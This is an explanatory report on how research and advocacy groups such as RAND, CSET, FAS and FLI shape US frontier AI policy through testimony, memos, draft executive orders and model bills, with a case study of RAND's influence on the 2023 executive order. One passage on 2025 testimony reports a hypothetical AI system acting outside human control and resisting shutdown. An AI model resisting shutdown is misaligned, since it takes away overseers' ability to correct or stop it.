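# How research and advocacy groups shape United States policy on frontier AI: testimony, analysis and draft bills

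## How outside organisations supply Congress and the White House with AI policy

United States policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, consists of a few federal provisions, a larger number of executive orders and agency programmes, and a growing set of state laws. Elected officials and civil servants adopt these texts, but people outside government often write the first version. Research institutes, advocacy groups and small consultancies publish reports and testify on what advanced models might do, send agencies detailed proposals, and sometimes give a legislator a finished bill. Few congressional offices employ anyone who has trained or tested a large model, so they need groups that can explain how such tests work and write rules about them in statutory language.

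### The route to a statute, and the shortcut

Anyone may draft a federal bill, but only a member of the House or Senate may introduce one. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual path. A member typically takes a proposal to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys put it into legislative language. Some members then release the text for comment, as a "discussion draft", before introducing it. Once introduced, the bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. Most bills stop there, because committees receive far more than they can consider and the chair decides which ones get attention.

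If the chair takes an interest, the committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses speak briefly and file longer written statements. The decisive meeting is the markup, where members vote on amendments. The wording may change completely there, because the chair can replace the introduced bill with a new draft and members can replace the whole text by amendment. A majority vote sends the bill to the full chamber. The House handles most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the members, which in practice means votes from both parties. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

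Many bills do not follow this sequence. A bill can advance without a hearing, and Congress can include a provision in a larger bill, such as the annual defence authorisation act. But a bill expires if it has not become law when its two-year Congress ends, and the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. A valid order has the force of law without a vote in Congress or an agency rulemaking, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains. Its authority must come from the Constitution or an existing statute, and it cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Agency specialists propose many orders, and White House staff write others. Transition teams may prepare some before an inauguration so that a new president can sign them on the first day. Under the usual procedure,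 which Richards traces to an order by President Kennedy in *Executive Orders* (2021), the Office of Management and Budget coordinates comments on a draft.

The next president can cancel an executive order with a signature. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, George H. W. Bush issued an order in 1992 on what federal contractors must tell employees about unions, Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001 and Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Agency regulations last somewhat better because repealing one requires an often slow procedure, according to FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, which draws on an earlier Congressional Research Service analysis. Outside groups therefore have to choose between executive orders, which are fast but may be reversed after an election, and a slower route on which most proposals fail.

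### What the organisations produce

Reports come first, usually before anyone in government has a draft. They alert staff to a problem and give them terms for discussing it. Their authors have little control over what happens next, and any law that resembles a report can come years later.

A policy memo is shorter and much more specific. It names the agency that should act, the legal authority it should use and the likely cost, so it is useful to someone drafting an order or an amendment. A good example appears in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). It concerns Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The memo objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the classified benchmarks and decides which models meet them. It proposes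 that the Defense Department assign the testing to federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit institutions that do research for the government under long-term contracts. The memo cites the procurement rule that would permit this, leaves the final decision with the NSA director, and suggests $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or a one-year pilot if that money is unavailable. These ranges are wide, and the memo acknowledges that a firm figure would need a formal estimate, but an official who liked the idea could turn it into a directive fairly quickly.

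Outside organisations testify at congressional hearings. RAND's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) was a statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and RAND then published it in a standing testimony series. The written version probably matters more than the few minutes of speaking, because staff can go back to it when they start drafting. The committee picks its witnesses, so an invitation is also a sign of existing interest. It would be a mistake to credit a witness with an idea that the chair had already decided to pursue.

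Outside organisations mostly submit comment letters later in the process, when an agency publishes a proposed rule and asks for views. These letters can shape the definitions and deadlines that determine how much a law requires. Agencies and the White House also ask for comments before drafting a policy. In early 2025, a request for ideas on the administration's AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 replies.

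A model bill is complete legislative text, written outside government and offered to lawmakers for introduction. It saves a small office weeks of work. State legislators often have little staff, so they have more reason than senators to use one. In Congress, the text normally goes through Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys may reword it heavily while keeping the policy mechanism.

Technical assistance is expert help with drafting, which lawmakers and officials often request. It can happen at any stage from the first draft to the last amendment. For example, a staff member might ask a researcher whether a definition would cover the wrong companies, and the researcher might send back a better one. This may be the most effective channel, but it is the hardest to study because so little of it reaches the public record.

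Finally, an organisation can supply people. Fellowship programmes place specialists in congressional offices and agencies, where they draft text, prepare questions for hearings and decide which outside experts to call. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress as fellows since 1973. Executive agencies can also borrow staff from universities and similar bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the home institution typically continues to pay them.

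### Five organisations

RAND is by far the largest. It began in 1946 as a project for the Army Air Forces, became an independent nonprofit two years later, and now runs four federally funded research centres. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue in the 2025 financial year at $469.7 million after subcontracts, and the federal agencies listed there provided about 71 per cent of that. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which use a different accounting basis, show contributions rising from $32.7 million in 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025, of which donors restricted $71.9 million. These totals cover every subject RAND studies, from health to housing. RAND says it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes". Its researchers do make recommendations in testimony and reports, so in practice this means that RAND does not campaign as an institution.

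The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a centre within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service and has no separate legal existence. It opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence community's research agency who later became RAND's chief executive. Within a few years it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, many of them built on large datasets about chips, patents and scientific talent. Its formal position, set out in its *Funding Policy*, resembles RAND's. CSET does not advocate for policies, though its publications may include the researchers' own assessments, and policymakers' questions help set its research agenda.

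Scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945 to argue for civilian control of nuclear energy. It is a 501(c)(3) charity funded mainly by grants. It is much smaller than RAND and more willing to take sides, endorsing individual bills and training outsiders to write memos like those described above. Its 2026 fellowship received 3,700 applications, which suggests that many people now want to do this work.

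The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is also a charity, and it campaigns openly. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started it in 2014. It is independent of other funders largely because of a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million on paper, from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network. FLI lobbies in Washington and Brussels, supports and opposes specific bills, and makes grants, including $1.5 million to FAS in September 2024 for work on AI and global risk.

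Unlike the other organisations, Gladstone AI is a private company. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris built it around briefing government officials on AI. It had four people when it became widely known in March 2024 through a report that the State Department had commissioned for about $250,000. The report made detailed recommendations for new legislation, but the department was not bound by them.

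Narrower organisations have grown up around these five since about 2020. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a separate Action Fund for lobbying. Encode began as a student movement and now sponsors state bills, often with the Secure AI Project. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies Congress. The Institute for Law & AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supply legal and technical analysis. Fathom promotes a single regulatory design, in which private bodies licensed by the government would check AI models. The Center for AI Policy wrote model legislation for Congress until it ran out of money in 2025.

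### How tax and disclosure law shape the writing

Tax law explains much of the difference in tone between a CSET report and an Encode press release, though temperament also plays a part. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts, but the charity may do only limited lobbying. The IRS explains that, by default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which is judged on the facts of each case. A charity that wants certainty can elect a spending test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limit as 20 per cent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on charitable purposes, then falling percentages of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million a year could put $650,000 into lobbying. For an institution with RAND's expenses, about $544 million in 2025, the ceiling would be less than a fifth of one per cent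 of spending. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and one that does so persistently over four years can lose its exemption.

The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines lobbying for charities that elect the expenditure test. A message to a legislator or legislative staff is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Proposals that nobody has introduced yet count as specific legislation, so model bills do too.

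The regulation makes a large exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Despite the word "nonpartisan", such work may reach a firm conclusion and even support a pending bill. It must present the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion, and it must not be distributed only to one side or directly urge readers to contact legislators. One example in the regulation is a pesticide study that calls a Senate bill an appropriate remedy and names the undecided senators. The study is exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it told readers to write to those senators. This partly explains why think-tank reports argue at length for a measure without asking readers to act.

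Another exception covers technical advice to a government body that has asked for it in writing. It is narrower than what people in Washington casually call "technical assistance". According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, which explains the same test, the request must come in the name of the committee, and the answer must be available to every member. Helping a senator's aide improve the senator's bill in response to a phone call does not qualify.

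The tax definition of lobbying generally does not cover attempts to persuade an executive agency. The regulation's examples of what falls outside the definition include sending an agency detailed proposed rules for carrying out a new statute. A charity can therefore draft for the executive branch with much less worry about its lobbying limit than when it drafts for Congress.

Groups that want to lobby without a limit set up a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation. The IRS says lobbying may be such an organisation's "sole or primary activity", but donations to it are not deductible as charitable contributions. Usually, a charity publishes research and an affiliated 501(c)(4) lobbies, as with the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund.

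A separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, governs disclosure. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025), a guide from the nonprofit Alliance for Justice, lists three conditions for registration. An organisation with its own staff lobbyists must register only if it meets all three: an employee makes more than one lobbying contact, that employee spends about a fifth of their time on lobbying over three months, and the organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Contacts about executive orders count as lobbying contacts, but testimony to a committee, publications and comments on proposed rules do not. Research done specifically for use in lobbying contacts still counts towards the totals of time and money.

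| What a charity does | Disclosure law | Tax law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a model bill to a senator's office | Lobbying contact | Direct lobbying, unless an exception applies |
| Testifies on its own initiative against a pending bill | Not a contact | Direct lobbying, unless an exception applies |
| Gives a committee the advice it requested in writing | Not a contact if it is testimony for the hearing record | Exempt |
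| Sends White House staff a draft executive order | Lobbying contact | Generally not lobbying |
| Comments on a proposed agency rule | Not a contact | Not lobbying |

Even the activities marked as contacts often leave no public record. A think tank need not register if it spreads its meetings among a dozen experts who each spend less than a fifth of the working week on lobbying. The Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) also counts only executive officials who work in the White House, are political appointees or hold the most senior ranks, which excludes most career staff at a technical agency. According to AFJ, charities that have elected the spending test may use the narrower tax definitions when they estimate their executive-branch lobbying, so they report even less of it. A group's absence from the lobbying register is therefore poor evidence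 that it did not influence a text.

### A common funder

Several of these organisations have received money from Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and advises the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) put the couple's giving through it at more than $4 billion across all causes, and claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards. Its grants to policy organisations support that claim reasonably well. Open Philanthropy launched CSET with $55 million in January 2019 and later added $42 million. It has also given to RAND. RAND's 2025 donor list includes a fund acting on Coefficient's recommendation, Tallinn of FLI, and Longview, a philanthropic adviser that Coefficient supported in its early days.

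The Horizon Institute for Public Service belongs to the same network. The nonprofit started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy as its main backer. It recruits people with expertise in AI and biotechnology, trains them, and places them for a year or two in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for committees in both chambers. Horizon responded to the resulting criticism by saying that its funders have no say in choosing or placing fellows, and that fellows work for their host offices. That fairly describes how such fellowships operate, but it does not fully answer the objection, which is less about instructions from donors than about who is selected. A programme that selects for interest in the risks of advanced AI will fill offices with people who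 take those risks seriously.

Moskovitz's investment in the AI company Anthropic added to the complaint. He took part in its first large funding round in 2021 and moved the stake, by then worth some $500 million, into his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The same article acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them. If so, the money did not change anyone's views, but it determined which views had staff, an office and time to write behind them. Endorsements of a bill from three grantees of one foundation are also weaker evidence of broad agreement than endorsements from three unconnected groups. FLI and Gladstone AI depend much less on Moskovitz's money. FLI took some early Open Philanthropy grants but has its own fortune, and Gladstone produced its best-known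 report for the government.

### Kinds of evidence that a group shaped a text

Claims of influence are common in this field, but few come with proof. An endorsement is the weakest evidence, since it shows only that a group supported a text at the time. Sponsors collect endorsements after drafting to show support, and a group may endorse a bill it had no part in.

Matching wording is better evidence that a group influenced a bill, provided the wording is distinctive. If an unusual definition, or an odd combination of duties and deadlines, appears first in a group's proposal and later in a bill, the most likely explanation is copying. But both texts may have drawn on the same source. The 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 computing operations in training as a reporting threshold, and the figure has since appeared in many texts, so a bill that contains it may have taken it from the order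 or from another bill. A match in ideas alone is weaker evidence, since several groups often propose the same thing within months of each other. In Congress, the absence of matching wording proves little, because Legislative Counsel may have rewritten the sentence.

Released documents can establish who met whom, when, and on what terms. Papers that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show how the White House hired a CSET researcher and who paid his salary, but they do not show that CSET or its funder chose the policies he worked on. An email with draft text attached, dated before the official version and sharing its language, would be much stronger evidence of influence. Such emails rarely surface, partly because the Act does not cover Congress or the president's immediate staff, where most of this drafting happens.

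Participants also make statements about their own role, and the value of these depends on who is speaking. An advocacy group that takes credit for a law is also addressing its donors. An official who says that a provision came from an outside group has less to gain and may be inviting criticism, so that statement deserves the most weight, especially if it names the provision. The evidence is strongest when there is also a dated draft with matching wording. Even then, it shows only where the text came from, and usually nobody can tell whether officials would have written much the same thing without help.

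## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

Jason Matheny joined RAND in 2022, after about fifteen months in White House technology posts. On 8 March 2023 he told the Senate homeland security committee that private companies were developing AI faster than the government could adapt to it. The statement RAND published lists eight actions. Most concerned the government's own practices, such as purchasing, hiring and gathering intelligence on foreign developers. Two could have led to rules for private companies. Matheny suggested that officials consider a regulatory framework for AI and consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and how it is used. He gave no thresholds and did not say who should have to do what.

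Six months later his colleague Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee a much more specific list of recommendations. Alstott had also come to RAND from the White House, where he and Matheny had worked together. On 19 September, Alstott (2023) argued in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that oversight had to cover the chips, the training run and the release of a powerful model, because nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has put the whole model online. Four of his six recommendations dealt with those stages, and the other two dealt with synthetic DNA, because he expected AI to make it steadily easier for a lone attacker to cause a pandemic.

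Alstott's written statement contains three numerical thresholds: 10,000 chips, 10^26 operations and 50 base pairs of DNA. The hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that he mentioned only the chip threshold when he spoke. He left out the threshold of 10^26 operations, which later spread through American AI law.

In the questions afterwards, Alstott said that RAND was still running an experiment to compare how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. His written claim that existing models could already help with pandemic attacks therefore went somewhat beyond RAND's own results. CSET's Dewey Murdick, on the same panel, thought the necessary information was already so easy to get that other measures mattered more. Alstott also said that the government could check certain models and give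 "a green light or a red light" to their release. That would be licensing, which requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a model. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican present, was alarmed about AI but said he understood about half of the recommendations. He said it was "just not going to happen" that senators would work out the details and draft a bill.

The White House moved faster. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 41 days after the hearing.

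### The six recommendations beside the order

Section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, contains the safety and security provisions. Its main duties fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company could not easily tell in advance whether an unfinished model would qualify, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions. Until it did, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

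| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; Commerce proposes rules on foreign cloud customers | Reporting became a duty; customer checks covered foreigners only; no security duty for clusters |
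| Require security against theft and leaks for models above 10^26 operations | Developers report what security they have | Weakened to disclosure |
| Independent assessment before, during and after training, with the option of holding a model back | Developers report the results of their own tests | Weakened; no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such provision | Absent |
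| Customer checks by sellers of gene synthesis services and machines | A screening framework, tied to federal research funding | Weakened to a funding condition |
| Screening of DNA fragments above a length such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length given | Weakened to a funding condition |

The order's requirement to report computing clusters came closest to what Alstott wanted. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. But the threshold, 10^20 operations a second, was much higher than Alstott's example of 10,000 chips. An Nvidia H100, the leading training chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 100,000 of them, or half that number in 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster at the threshold, running at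 its theoretical maximum, could train a model requiring 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so a company could have trained such a model more slowly on a cluster too small to report.

Alstott wanted developers to have a duty to protect their models, and he wanted it to cover the people handling the hardware as well as the code. The order required developers to describe the physical and digital protections around their training runs and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It set no minimum standard for security, so a company with poor security could comply by reporting it. Officials would at least have known about the problem, and a company might have improved its defences before describing them to the government.

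Biden's order differed most from Alstott's proposals on testing. Alstott compared his main proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Independent assessors would examine a model before training, at intervals during it and again before release, and an unsafe model could be held back until its developer fixed it. The order required companies to report how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report whatever testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events. Section 4 did not require an outside assessor or allow an official to stop a release. The Department of Homeland Security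 was to study AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear threats and recommend rules, possibly including mandatory safety evaluations.

Section 4 of the order has no counterpart to the safe harbour, which would have let companies and agencies tell each other about safety problems. A new advisory board at Homeland Security was to advise on incident response, but the reporting duties applied only to companies, which had to report to the government.

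The order included milder versions of Alstott's two DNA recommendations. He wanted every seller of synthetic DNA to check its customers and screen its products, and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to check their customers too. The order told the White House science office to "encourage" screening through a framework covering both suspicious sequences and suspicious buyers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. A company that sold nothing to federally funded laboratories could ignore the framework, but the threat of losing those customers was probably a strong incentive for most suppliers. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test the screening and report on it every year, which Alstott had not asked for.

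### What the president had power to order

The proposals that were adopted match the president's legal powers fairly closely. Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct and survey industries important to national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) later proposed permanent rules, placing them among the Commerce Department's regulations for industrial base surveys. The power to survey an industry is a reasonable basis for asking companies what models they are training, but a much weaker basis for forbidding them to release those models.

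The cloud provisions relied on emergency economic powers and an existing national emergency over malicious foreign cyber activity. This explains why they covered only foreign customers, while Alstott wanted checks on everyone running a very large computation. For DNA screening, the president used the government's role as a research funder. A safe harbour protecting companies from lawsuits, or an agency with power to hold models back, would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. White House staff therefore could not have delivered all six recommendations in full by executive order, even if they had wanted to.

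### Senator Cruz's claim

On 13 September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding that he explain RAND's part in the order. Cruz asserted in the letter that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He presented the order as part of a wider campaign by the administration to control speech.

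The claim is wrong, though it has some basis. Five of the six subjects appear in section 4, but only cluster reporting became a direct duty on companies in roughly the form Alstott proposed. The order has no safe harbour. It also lacks the power to hold models back, which would have been the best support for Cruz's complaint that the government planned to control AI development. Cruz also wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies" developing or considering an AI model. Alstott had described the general threshold, 10^26 operations, as several times more than anyone had used before, so it was above every existing model when Biden signed the order.

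Cruz had better evidence for his claim that RAND had helped to write the order. He relied on a December 2023 Politico investigation by Brendan Bordelon. According to the letter's summary, Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Matheny told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and "a key executive action" expected the following week, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. As chief executive, he had reason to make his staff's work sound important, but he said this before there was any controversy to manage, and it is consistent with Bordelon's reporting.

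RAND did not deny the work. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND researches important topics and then shares its research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had supplied expertise on request. Both statements could be true even if Alstott and his colleagues sent drafts.

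Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre working on biological and technological threats, said in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that his centre had not been directly involved in the order and had not known about it. He also pointed out that the provisions on securing model weights came from voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies months before his centre reported on the subject. This weakens the case for attributing every similarity between the order and RAND's work to RAND's influence.

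The figure of 10^26 is stronger evidence of RAND's influence, because it is precise and somewhat arbitrary, and Alstott put it in writing six weeks before Biden signed the order. But if RAND was already sending drafts to the White House by September, the testimony and the order may both come from the same private discussions, and someone in government could have suggested the number first. The order also contains thresholds that Alstott did not propose, including the lower one for biological models. Most likely, RAND supplied the main number or helped to settle it, and officials and other advisers did much of the rest.

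### Technical assistance or influence

An AI researcher quoted by Politico said RAND would have been a "technical assistance operation" if it had helped officials write down their own priorities, but became an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions in the first place. Critics then took up the distinction, and Liberty Nation reproduced the researcher's words. Nevo called the Politico article conspiratorial in tone and said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do".

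Both descriptions can be true of the same work. An official may ask for help with the wording of a reporting rule and also receive an opinion about who should report and at what threshold. The distinction is especially hard to draw here because Matheny and Alstott had left the White House only the year before, and former colleagues who asked them for advice already knew roughly what they would recommend. The arrangement was not improper in itself, since tax law generally does not treat drafting for the executive branch as lobbying. The stronger complaint is that outsiders had no chance to challenge the drafts, whereas Alstott made his recommendations in public and under oath, where Murdick and the senators could challenge them.

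RAND's funding strengthened the complaint. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny put towards a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), a notice from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) shows that a second gift, of $10.5 million in October 2023, went to similar purposes, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. The two gifts make up the $16 million in Cruz's letter. The second arrived in the month the order was signed, probably too late to pay for much of the drafting.

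The gifts continued after the controversy. Good Ventures reported $2.5 million in April 2024 and another $5 million that July. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million, which Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, formerly directed by Alstott. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025, bringing the total for the six gifts to $32 million. Although this was a small part of RAND's income over the period, Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the money, so he could build up AI policy work without waiting for a government client to commission it.

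VentureBeat also traced the links between RAND's AI researchers and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Cruz put more emphasis on links to companies. He wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but this was probably out of date, since VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. It is a grant-maker funded by one couple, though one of them, Moskovitz, did hold a stake in Anthropic.

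The House science committee raised the subject before Cruz did. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that the committee wrote to NIST in December 2023 with concerns about how research from groups such as RAND might affect the testing work Biden had assigned to the agency.

### Revocation, and the threshold that survived

Commerce published its proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024, two days before Cruz's letter. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, covering their plans for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the rule counted clusters networked at 300 gigabits a second or faster, where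 the order had used 100. Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* explains that the rule rested mainly on the order and the Defense Production Act.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the reliance on computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. A fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, because computation measures the effort that went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computation. But a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. A threshold is therefore a sensible trigger for a duty to report, although it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is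 safe.

The rule was still a proposal when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A second Trump order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's. RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter as evidence of RAND's ambitions.

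Several texts written after the order, including California's 2025 law, define frontier models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the order itself was cancelled. Legislators had practical reasons to reuse the figure, since developers and their lawyers already knew it, and a federal precedent, even a cancelled one, is easier to defend than a new number. In 2023 the threshold covered only future models, but the leading developers began to cross it as training runs grew, so laws that copied it placed duties on existing products.

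### RAND's work for Congress since the revocation

RAND continued to testify in 2025. On 25 March, Jim Mitre, who led its work on global and emerging risks, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity with witnesses from the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). He discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across most tasks. According to The Washington Times (2025), he warned of "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not retaliate. He also described a system that might act outside human control and resist being turned off.

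Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best human programmers. Alstott had told senators which companies to regulate and at what threshold, whereas Mitre wanted the government to plan for events that companies might cause. That subject suited a defence committee better and was easier to raise under an administration that had just cancelled Biden's rules. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted the Pentagon to work with AI developers as quickly as possible.

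RAND's reports that autumn were similarly broad. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* page lists an October 2025 report by Ian Mitch and colleagues, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. *Governance Approaches* returned to the security of advanced models. In November, RAND published Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* and a proposal for a national AI strategy by Michael Mazarr and Anca Agachi.

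Alstott's idea of checking models before release then regained support from the Trump administration. By May 2026 national security concerns were pushing the administration towards oversight it had earlier opposed, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). In June, Executive Order 14409 asked developers for early access to certain frontier models. In one respect it is closer to Alstott's third recommendation than Biden's order was, because government testers can examine a model themselves instead of reading a company's account of its own tests. But developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The resemblance is weak evidence of RAND's influence, since many other groups had proposed testing before release by then.

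## CSET, chip export controls and researchers who moved into government

Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, testified alongside Alstott at the Senate hearing of 19 September 2023. Alstott recommended six actions, some with specific numbers, while Murdick organized his proposals under three questions for sorting through warnings about new technology: which threats are both near and serious, whether the government already has the powers to deal with them, and whether it would notice if the situation changed. Most of his proposals did not specify a threshold, a deadline or a responsible agency.

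That is fairly typical of CSET, which mainly supplies evidence and options. Its staff build the datasets behind its reports, translate Chinese policy documents and maintain AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies. They also answer requests from agencies. For example, CSET sent the Commerce Department's export control bureau a comment on the security of chip supply chains. Congressional staff can use this material for many purposes, but its influence is hard to trace because a table of market shares does not contribute wording to a statute.

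### What became of Murdick's proposals

Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, wanted the government to track harm from AI through voluntary and compulsory incident reports. Biden's order, signed six weeks later, included only a narrow version, telling the health department to plan a central record of harm caused by AI in medical care. State laws, starting with California's 2025 act, made reporting compulsory for frontier developers. Murdick probably deserves little of the credit, because he did not define an incident or say who should report one, and many other groups were asking for the same thing.

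Murdick also wanted officials to encourage a market of outside auditors and red teams. The order relied on companies to report their own tests. Fathom's later plan for government-licensed private inspectors goes much further than anything he proposed. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that Congress should support third-party auditing, transparency duties for developers and protection for whistleblowers. In May 2025 she testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee examining the theft of AI trade secrets. By then Congress was more interested in competition with China, as RAND's witness had also found that spring.

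Murdick thought officials should work out what existing law let them do before creating new institutions, and said that, to his knowledge, nobody had finished doing this. He said a new agency might eventually be useful for overseeing other agencies' use of AI and filling gaps between them, but it would take time and money to set up, and Congress should not wait for it. Romney leaned the other way, telling the witnesses that a chief executive would begin by putting one person in charge, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record. The White House did roughly what Murdick suggested, though it acted through an executive order, which left it little choice.

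Murdick's firmest proposal was that the government require all sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The existing federal guidance, from 2010, was voluntary. Biden's funding condition fell short of a universal requirement, and in May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework behind that condition.

Murdick and Alstott disagreed about how much chatbots added to the risk of a biological attack. Murdick argued that someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could already find protocols online, learn basic laboratory technique from YouTube and order a school-level kit for engineering bacteria. He said chatbots only gathered this information in one place, so the government should control the physical materials. In January 2024, RAND published the experiment that Alstott had described to the senators. It showed no statistically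 significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Murdick was therefore probably right about the models of 2023, but by mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were adding safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that these would help a novice make a biological weapon.

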